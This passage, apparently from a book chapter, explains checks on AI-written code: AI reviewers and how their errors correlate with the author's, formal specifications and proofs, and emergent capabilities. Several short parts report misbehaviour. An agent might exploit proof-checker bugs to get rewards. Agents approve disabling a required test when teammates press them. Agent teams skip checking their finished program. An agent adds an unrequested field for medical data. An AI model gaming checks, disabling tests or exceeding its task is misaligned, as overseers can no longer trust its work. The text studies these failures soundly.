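The clinic's staff could find many of the remaining problems, such as the short appointments for new patients, by trying the page, without reading any code. Checks like these require knowledge of the clinic, which a programmer who understood every line of the code might lack.

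Other faults don't show on the screen, like the stored medical details, or rarely occur while someone is trying the page, like two bookings made at the same instant. The developer could look for these in the parts of the code that save bookings, identify patients and handle cancellations, which is much less work than studying all 1,100 lines. An AI reviewer might also find them, if it doesn't share the assumptions of the model that wrote the page.

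None of the checks the page passed shows whether anyone at the clinic could change it safely. That may not matter much if an agent is always available and always succeeds. Otherwise, the clinic should find out before the page needs changing. The manager can start by asking the developer to explain, without looking at the code, what happens to the reason for a visit when a patient cancels.

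## AI reviewers and the errors they share with the code's author

The clinic's developer could give the booking page to an AI reviewer, a model that examines a code change and either reports defects or accepts it. A review takes minutes and costs very little, so the clinic could have every change reviewed. But the reviewer helps only if it notices problems that the page's author missed, and language models make many of the same mistakes as one another.

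### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest reviewer receives only the diff, a list of the lines a change adds and removes. More capable reviewers run in the same kind of loop as a coding agent, so they can open other files, run the program and write their own tests. They then comment on particular lines, give a verdict, or both. When Shen and colleagues tested reviewers on patches from SWE-bench Verified, they gave them the issue description, the whole project with the patch applied, and a command line. They told the reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect.

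A reviewer can miss a defect or raise a false alarm, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A reviewer that flags all code misses no defects, but developers soon stop reading its comments.

### CriticGPT and OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI ran into this trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Critiques are hard to rate when nobody knows the code's faults, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded them. The contractors then rated critiques partly on whether these mentioned the inserted bug, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the raters would prefer.

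CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without it, even though the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The code consisted of short extracts, and CriticGPT couldn't look at the rest of a project.

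By December 2025 OpenAI had built a reviewer into Codex that could read the whole project and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that GPT-5 found many serious problems from the diff alone but raised many false alarms. When it could also see the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. In the clinic's case, the line that marks an appointment as cancelled looks complete in the diff, but a reviewer that opens the database table will find the reason for the visit still there.

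OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. By its reasoning, a comment is worth making if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0,

where P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage a false alarm does. Rearranging gives P > (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. If the defect would cost an hour to fix later, the reviewer should mention it when the chance of being right is above 23%. If it would expose patients' records and take 100 hours to clean up, a chance of one in 400 is enough. The clinic would therefore want to hear even faint suspicions about medical data but not about button colours, and OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance with written instructions.

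The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures measure how useful the comments were, not how many defects the reviewer missed. The 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comments may have been fine or may have contained defects that the reviewer didn't notice.

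In a separate test on known bugs in OpenAI's own code, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. This might be because Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, or Codex's bugs may simply have been harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Which comments developers use

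Developers on public projects have been much less receptive to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. The adopted suggestions from agents also increased the code's length and complexity more than those from people did.

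The data end in November 2025 and cover many different review tools, so they don't contradict OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer. Low adoption also doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong, because a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague, and at least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment.

More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers made such comments too, but also asked why the code worked as it did, discussed tests and explained things to the author. At the clinic, a question such as "Why does this form ask for the reason for the visit?" might help more than a list of small corrections.

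AI reviewers are especially bad at judging whether something is necessary. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a particular project. No compiler or test can check whether such an instruction is true or still needed. Three AI reviewers with access to the full projects raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people raised. They almost never objected that an instruction was unnecessary or out of date, though people often did. The AI reviewers may have raised other valid concerns that the benchmark didn't count, and the results may not apply to code, since instruction files are prose.

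### What a review gate lets through

Some teams don't let a change proceed until an AI reviewer accepts it. In November 2026 Shen and colleagues measured how well this works by giving three Claude 5.5 models their rechecked sample of 90 Django patches, 55 of them wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The table gives the share of wrong patches each reviewer accepted.

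| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer, and Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at any setting.

Suppose Opus at high effort reviews 1,000 patches and 16.7% of them are wrong, the same share as among the Django patches in the benchmark's released data. It would accept about 76 of the 167 wrong patches and 785 of the 833 correct ones. Of the 861 accepted patches, 8.8% would be wrong, roughly half the original share. Opus would also reject 48 correct patches, about a third of everything it rejects. For an agent that gets half its patches wrong, the same review would reduce the share of wrong patches only to about 33%.

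At 12 cents a review, halving the number of wrong patches is a bargain. It is a poor reason to stop checking, though.

The 45% may overstate how often the reviewer missed a real error. In 32 of the 55 cases, the patch may have failed only on behaviour that nobody had asked for. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32 patches and 8 of the other 23, or 35%. It accepted only one of the six patches that broke a clear requirement, but six cases are too few to support a much lower estimate, and Opus itself judged what the issues required.

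The study's first author develops Trust My Bot, a product that puts every change through this kind of review gate, and another author belongs to the same project. However, the results give little support to such products, and the researchers publicly registered their plan for the Opus tests before the reviews began.

A reviewer's verdict also leaves out some of what it noticed. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect that made the patch wrong. It may have decided that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour. A reviewer of the clinic's page could likewise note that cancelled appointments keep their medical details, then accept the page because the manager never asked for them to be deleted. Someone who reads the comments can correct that decision, but an automatic gate that checks only the verdict will let the code through.

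### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses 45% of wrong patches, it is tempting to add another and require both to accept. Suppose that each misses a share p of the wrong patches, and that the correlation between their misses is r. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss a share p². Each reviewer's misses have a variance of p(1 − p), so their covariance is r·p(1 − p), and the share that both miss is

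p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.45, this is 0.20 when r = 0 and 0.33 when r = 0.5. The second reviewer removes more than half of the errors the first one missed when r = 0, about a quarter when r = 0.5, and none when r = 1.

In Shen and colleagues' data, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 13 of the same patches. They both missed 21, which corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.57. Adding Haiku to Opus would therefore have caught five more wrong patches, rather than the 13 expected from independent reviewers. Some of the 21 may be acceptable patches that both reviewers rightly passed, in which case their true errors overlap less than this.

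Reviewing again with the same model may add even less. The researchers had Opus review 20 of the patches at high effort a second time, and none of its verdicts changed.

Two reviewers can make correlated errors even if they have nothing in common, because some defects are hard for both to find. Suppose half of all defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. On any single defect, one reviewer's result has no influence on the other's. Each reviewer misses 45% of all defects, and both miss (0.1² + 0.8²)/2, or about 33%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

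Adding many more reviewers doesn't fully solve this, and it can increase false alarms. Ten reviewers would still all miss the same 5% or so of the defects, nearly all of which are hard ones. If each reviewer also independently rejected 6% of correct patches, at least one would object to 46% of the correct patches.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This makes failures extremely rare if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities.

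Each student used the same specification to write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, based on simulated radar data. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed on the same test twice.

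About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of those cases. The failures also overlapped between the universities, so copying among students is an unlikely explanation.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. Compilers and tests may also catch the slips that only one person makes, leaving mostly shared misconceptions. Something similar probably happens with coding agents. The clinic's agent found its misspelt variable by running its tests, before a reviewer could see it, but the agent's assumptions about patients and time zones were still in the code.

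Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that calculations can overstate reliability when they assume versions fail independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program.

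### Mistakes the reviewer shares with the author

The same formula applies to an author and a reviewer. If each misunderstands 10% of a project's requirements (p = 0.1) and their misunderstandings have a correlation of 0.5 (r = 0.5), the chance that the reviewer misunderstands a requirement the author has misunderstood is p + r(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. A reviewer that understands 90% of the requirements would therefore miss more than half of the author's misunderstandings, because the two tend to misunderstand the same requirements.

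Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, looked for such blind spots in three small experiments. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug per function, and AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. The first set had textbook errors, such as forgetting that most century years aren't leap years. Claude found all of them every time, so Zietsman's expectation that it would share the author's blind spots did not hold for ordinary bugs.

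The next set of bugs broke the conventions of particular professions. Claude still found three of the five in all five runs and a fourth in four of them. It never noticed the fifth, a function that estimated interest rates with a method bond traders don't use. It raised a different issue and called the function correct.

In the third experiment, four reviewing tools examined code with more obscure errors. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and for piston-engined aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this error in all five runs, while Claude and Codex missed it in all five. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. None of the tools ever caught a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes.

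Gemini's success shows that a model from another company can sometimes catch what the others miss. But a different model doesn't help if none of them has learned the rule, as with the diagnosis codes. Five functions per experiment are far too few to estimate how often either happens. The bugs were also chosen to test the hypothesis, and two of the four tools ran on Claude models. Zietsman's test scenarios caught every bug, but whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were.

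A reviewer without a specification still brings general knowledge of how programs should behave, as the first experiment showed. Zietsman argues that such a reviewer is checking the code against itself, which goes too far in general but holds for facts that only the clinic knows. No model has learned from its training data that this clinic gives new patients 45 minutes, so ten reviewers from ten companies could all accept the 30-minute appointments.

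In the first run of the second experiment, comments in the code accidentally gave the reviewer the professional conventions. Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer could compare the code with the comments. One accurate sentence from the receptionist might therefore help the clinic's reviewer more than adding another model.

### Reviewers in teams of agents

The reviewers discussed so far worked alone, but companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent's behaviour can affect another's. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No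 program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

Programs written by teams of agents generally caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 35 or 36 points with two Opus models, and five points or less with two other models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, on another task, which was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation. More capable models therefore don't consistently do better or worse in teams.

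In the sepsis task, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. Compared with a single agent, these teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often discovered that it was missing sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem after discovering it. Together, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the teams and the single agent. This is evidence of a diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole program. However, the link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker in the news task, and the behaviours were identified from the records by a model rather than a person.

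Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers didn't reliably help. They tried giving each coding agent its own reviewer, having the coding agents review one another, having the manager review everything, and telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. The experiments used only Claude models and involved conflicting goals, which makes them different from a search for ordinary bugs. But they suggest that a team can have many reviewers without anyone checking the finished program.

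Agents can also influence one another's verdicts. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a teammate asked Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required test. It approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four, eight or sixteen backed the request. A team that wants independent opinions from several reviewers should therefore collect all the verdicts before sharing any of them with the reviewers.

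### The PHP flaws

AI review has also found serious problems that people had failed to deal with. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. OpenAI said that AI found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

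*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of critical flaws in PHP. The flaws first drew serious attention in August, after AI companies reviewed the code. A security audit had found signs of one of them in 2024, but the small team of developers disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software. They also knew of no way for an attacker to use it to run code on a server, and work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. AI review made that flaw urgent but did not discover it.

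An audit of this kind avoids several difficulties of a review gate. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a server is wrong under almost any specification, so the reviewer doesn't need to know what the program's owner wanted. The reviewer can often confirm a suspected flaw by trying the attack. The possible damage is so great that many false alarms are worth checking. An audit is worthwhile if it finds one serious flaw, whereas a gate has to catch nearly all of them.

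The clinic's developer could apply this approach by telling an AI reviewer to try to cancel another patient's appointment, try to book one slot twice, and list everything the database keeps after a cancellation, rather than asking it whether the page is acceptable. The reviewer can demonstrate each result even if it shares every assumption of the model that wrote the page. The manager would still have to decide what to do about the findings.

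## Writing checkable specifications and proving code against them

The AI reviewer of the booking page had only one sentence to compare the code with. The clinic could add reviewers, or it could write down more of what the page must do, in a form a computer can check. Lahiri calls the second approach intent formalization and proposes that models write much of the specification. Models have also become very good at proving that code meets a specification, so the main difficulty is now getting the specification right.

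### One property at three levels

Lahiri's range of specifications starts with tests. Take the request to remove duplicates, from a user who wants every repeated number gone entirely. A test settles what should happen for one input:

`remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]`

Next come runtime contracts, conditions that a program checks each time it runs. In Python, the same property could be

`assert set(result) == {x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1}`

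This condition requires the result to contain exactly the numbers that appear once in the input. It applies to every list the program receives, but it catches a violation only when one occurs, which may be while a customer is using the program. Even so, Lahiri reports that model-written conditions of this kind caught one in eight bugs in a large collection of real bugs from Java projects.

A logical contract expresses the property in a language designed for proofs, such as Dafny:

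`ensures forall x :: x in result <==> multiset(numbers)[x] == 1`

Here "<==>" means "if and only if", and the multiset counts how often each number appears. Before the program runs, a tool called a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every possible list.

In some specialised languages, a specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. For example, 3DGen uses AI models to translate internet standards documents into a language for describing data formats. A compiler then turns each description into code that reads the format and is provably free of memory errors. 3DGen has produced such code for 20 network formats, but it depends on someone having built a language for that narrow purpose.

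A specification further along the range covers more inputs, but it may constrain each output less. Both contracts above would accept [4,3,1,1] as the answer for [1,2,3,2,4], because neither fixes the order of the result or forbids repeats in it. The test would reject that answer. Lahiri therefore recommends using the levels together.

### Sound and complete specifications

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct output for each input, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. (Barr and colleagues use the two words the other way round for test oracles.) An unsound specification can reject correct code, and somebody will probably investigate the failure. An incomplete specification can let faulty code pass with a valid proof.

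Lahiri gives an example of a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], it accepts the right answer, [2,3], and rejects [2,5] and [2,2], but it also accepts [2] and the empty list. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it for every pair of lists.

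The first condition is wrong because it requires every element in the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require every element in both lists to be in the result. Changing "if" to "if and only if" corrects this.

An automated check found the mistake without a program to test. It starts with inputs whose correct outputs are known and confirms that the specification accepts those outputs. It then alters the outputs and measures the share that the specification rejects. If the altered versions of [2,3] are [2,5], [2,2], [2] and the empty list, the original specification rejects two of the four and the corrected one rejects all four.

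*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to expert-reviewed specifications for about 1,000 programming-contest problems and found 60 that were incomplete, including one that accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list. The check depends on someone supplying correct outputs and on the altered outputs resembling mistakes that programs really make.

### How TiCoder questions the user

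TiCoder gets correct outputs by asking the user for them. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses its questions. A model first writes several candidate programs and several tests, where each test has an input and a proposed output. TiCoder then runs every test on every candidate. If *a* candidates pass a test and *b* fail it, the test scores min(*a*, *b*)/max(*a*, *b*), so an even split scores 1 and a test that all the candidates pass or all fail scores 0.

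Suppose that five of eight candidates for the "remove duplicates" request keep one copy of each number, and three drop repeated numbers entirely. A test on [1,2,3] scores 0, because all eight return the same list. A test proposing [1,2,3,4] as the output for [1,2,3,2,4] scores 3/5, so TiCoder shows it to the user, who judges whether the output is right. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the five candidates that produce that output and looks for a test that divides the other three. If the user answers that the input makes no sense, TiCoder discards nothing. When the questions end, the user gets the remaining candidates and the approved tests, and can reuse the tests to check later versions of the program.

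Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each judged AI-written code for three small functions, one without TiCoder and one with each of two versions of it. For every function, the programmer had to identify the one correct program among five. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder, 84% of the time when they answered its yes-or-no questions, and 64% of the time when they had to type the right output themselves. The improvement from 40% to 64% could be due to chance.

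This was a small study under favourable conditions. Nine of the 15 participants were academics, and the researchers had chosen tests that would each eliminate one or two faulty programs. TiCoder's proposals may also have influenced the answers. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 proposed agreed with it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves typed 3. If TiCoder had proposed 3, some of the first group might have agreed, and TiCoder would then have discarded the correct program.

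### What a proof checker does

Even with well-chosen questions, TiCoder's approved tests cover only a few inputs. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that code meets a specification for every input the specification covers.

A program can reverse the digits of a number by repeatedly taking off its last digit and adding that digit to the end of a second number, which starts at 0. Starting from 123 and 0, it reaches 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. At every step, moving the remaining digits across in the same way would give 321. A condition that stays true throughout a loop is called an invariant. To prove the program correct, it is enough to show that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the second number is the right answer once no digits remain. The same argument works for any starting number, so there is no need to test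 all 4.3 billion numbers that a 32-bit program accepts.

In Dafny and Verus (a similar tool for the programming language Rust), a person or model supplies the invariants and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the proof spells out the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. Unlimited attempts therefore don't make a proof less reliable, as they do a set of tests, unless the specification has a gap.

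Checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. According to a security notice from Openwall (2026), a researcher traced this to a kernel bug three days later. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another Lean bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof look checked. An honest proof is very unlikely to depend on such a bug, but an agent rewarded for every accepted proof could conceivably find one. This is a good reason to use more than one checker and keep them up to date.

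### How well models write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) defines "vericoding" as having a model write code from a formal specification along with a proof that the code meets it. In September 2025, 82% of the benchmark's tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of the nine models tested.

Proofs were still the weakest step in May 2026. On Xie and colleagues' contest problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from 97.5% of the descriptions and an adequate specification from 57%. Given both the code and the specification, it produced a valid proof on the first attempt for only 14%.

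By October, proofs of this kind were cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Part of the improvement came from feedback, since the agents could revise a rejected proof up to 40 times, and part came from a better model. Of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 solved 18 on its first attempt and 49 when allowed ten attempts.

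Larger programs are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write code and proofs for 43 projects with several connected parts, and the best agent fully completed 27. But *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (August 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that took 11.4 hours and $467 to verify a cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel by hand took about 20 person-years. The library and the kernel differ in size and kind, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how far costs have fallen.

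A failed proof can also reveal a bug. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an agent couldn't complete a proof about code that outputs pseudorandom bytes. The code worked when a program requested all the bytes in one call, but some bytes were wrong when the program requested them over several calls. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

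In the contest and cryptography results, the agents received a specification of what the code had to do. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company makes the verifier, don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch. Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from working out how to prove things to deciding what to prove.

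### A verified program that crashed

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that it works. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip, running it on huge numbers of partly random inputs. Over about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a 156-byte archive file that crashed the program. The file listed its contents as several exabytes of data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking that figure against the file's real size.

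The theorem is still true, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and someone else could have made this file. None of lean-zip's theorems covered the part that reads archive files. The agent also found a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, the code underlying every Lean program, which the proofs assumed was correct. Verification worked very well where the developers applied it, but both defects were in code they had not verified.

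### Whether people can check the specification

A verifier can check code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification matches what they meant. Lahiri considers this the central problem for the approach.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) replies that a specification is at least much easier to inspect than code. If an agent delivers a proof that its code meets a 25-line specification, people need to read only those 25 lines. For the booking page, one line might require that for any two bookings b and c with the same doctor,

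end(b) ≤ start(c) or end(c) ≤ start(b).

In plain English, the specification is that no doctor ever has overlapping appointments. The manager could confirm this or object that the clinic double-books on purpose. Either answer would settle whether double-booking is allowed, a question that is easy to miss when reading 1,100 lines of code.

Even short specifications written by experts can be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had agents audit the human-written specifications for 161 small programming problems. They judged 80 to be arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the 80, the main problem was a mistake in using Lean. For example, someone who means "if the list is empty, the result is 0" might write "the list is empty and the result is 0", which no program can satisfy for a non-empty list. Claude Opus 4.6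 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, so a successful proof did not show that the specification was right.

The audit also partly supports the reply, since the agents found these errors by comparing specifications with plain descriptions of the problems. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. A user can get a lot of help finding slips and contradictions, but much less help noticing that a clear, consistent requirement isn't what they wanted.

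Models are not yet reliable at writing the specification themselves. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model resolved 85% unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. The specifications it wrote typically constrained only part of the required behaviour. The correct specifications came from a system that could see the official fix and its tests, which no ordinary user has.

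*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification for messy real-world software is often longer and harder to write than the program. Even in Xie and colleagues' self-contained problems, the longest specification was 220 lines and the longest program 334.

When a specification is short because it is partial, someone who reads it instead of the code can miss things the program does. For example, a reader could notice the booking page's box for medical details in the code but not in 25 lines about appointments, and the proof would succeed with or without the box. The specification would also need lines that limit what the program may do, such as "the database stores only the patient's name and email address, the doctor and the time". The proof would then fail because of the box the agent added, even if nobody had thought of medical details in advance.

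### Security, usability and trained networks

Some security requirements don't depend on what the user wants. For example, hardly anyone wants a program to read memory that doesn't belong to its data. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, relies on such requirements to avoid writing new specifications. Its agents take small test programs that open-source projects already use for fuzzing and prove that these programs never crash. The project covered 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

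Each proof, however, covers only the way its test program uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. The test program opens some data, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this is safe for every input up to 64 megabytes. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. For 29 libraries, the researchers have written specifications meant to cover every legitimate sequence of calls. These are harder to prove because the sequences can be any length.

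Other security requirements depend on definitions that a quick reader may accept without checking. The clinic's specification might say, "Only the patient who made a booking can cancel it." An agent could define the patient as anyone who enters the right name and email address, and then prove that the page enforces this rule. A stranger who knows those details could still cancel appointments, and the manager would have to read the definition as well as the rule to notice.

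Formal specifications can cover only some parts of usability. A clinic could require its web page to show every appointment in the clinic's time zone, and a verifier could check that. It couldn't check whether an elderly patient will understand which button cancels an appointment, because that depends on the patient as well as the code. The staff have to watch some patients use the page to find out.

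The reply is weakest for trained networks. The clinic trained its no-show predictor because nobody could write down a rule for which patients will miss their appointments, so there is no short specification of the right answers for anyone to inspect. The clinic could specify a narrower property, such as that changing only a patient's district must not change the prediction. But the vericoding results are for ordinary code, not network weights. A proof of this property also wouldn't show that the predictions are accurate.

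The clinic has a better chance of proving properties of the code around the network. For instance, it could specify that a prediction may trigger an extra reminder but must never affect which slots the page offers. A proof of this would hold whatever the network had learned, and it would prevent the unfair treatment of patients from the outlying district.

### Spec-driven development

Many teams already ask agents to work from a specification, usually one written in ordinary prose. This is called spec-driven development, and GitHub's Spec Kit is one tool for it. Lahiri notes that these documents make it easier to trace code back to requirements, but that no machine can check code against them.

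A specification can still reveal a gap before anyone writes code. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a process at Salesforce in which agents first record the required behaviour, their assumptions and any open questions. The agents look up facts in the existing code and refer matters of judgement to people. While building a control that disconnects part of a mobile app's screen from its data, they asked a person only whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep the part that never changes. The team chose to clear the whole value. This contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft, so the agents corrected the specification before continuing.

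The Salesforce agents also turned each success criterion into tests and kept a table linking every criterion to its code and tests. A machine can run those tests but can't prove that they match the written criteria. If a model misreads a criterion, its tests may repeat the mistake, as Kimi K3's did. Pandey reports on the team's own process and doesn't compare it with another, so the account can't show how often tests repeat a misreading.

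Ma and colleagues did make this comparison, and found that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Giving the agent a structured prose specification did not solve the problem. The clinic's manager should still write the prose first, because the staff can read and correct it. A sentence such as "when a patient cancels, delete the reason for the visit" can then become a test or a contract, which the current booking page would fail.

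## Capabilities and behaviour that developers did not design

The clinic's developer can write a test for "delete the reason for the visit" because somebody thought of that requirement, but nobody could list everything to test for in the language model that produced the page. The model may be able to translate the page into Welsh, explain a blood test or find a way into another clinic's database, whether or not its developers considered these uses.

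An emergent capability is an ability of a trained system that its developers didn't design or deliberately train for. Researchers also call an ability emergent if nobody predicted it, if it appeared suddenly as models grew, or if nobody noticed it until after release. An ability can meet any of these conditions without the others. For example, a company might correctly predict that its next model will be good at hacking, even though it doesn't train the model to hack. An ability that improves gradually can go unnoticed for years if no test measures it.

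Unlike a bug, an emergent capability needn't contradict any request. Developers usually discover one by giving the model a task, and removing it may damage useful abilities that depend on the same skills. The box for medical details that the agent added to the booking page is easier to remove, because a developer can find it in the code and delete it.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. In one, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights.

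Another example was a test of word meanings in context. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion weights and no major change of architecture, so anyone who had ruled out the ability because of GPT-3's failure would have been wrong.

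Wei and colleagues also pointed out that the developers had not explicitly included these tasks in training, and that people probably don't know everything such models can do. Because this claim is about design, it would hold even if every ability had improved smoothly.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts, such as the digits of a long sum, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is p¹⁰. If the researcher counts mistakes instead, the expected number is 10(1 − p).

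| Accuracy per part | Answers entirely right | Average mistakes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
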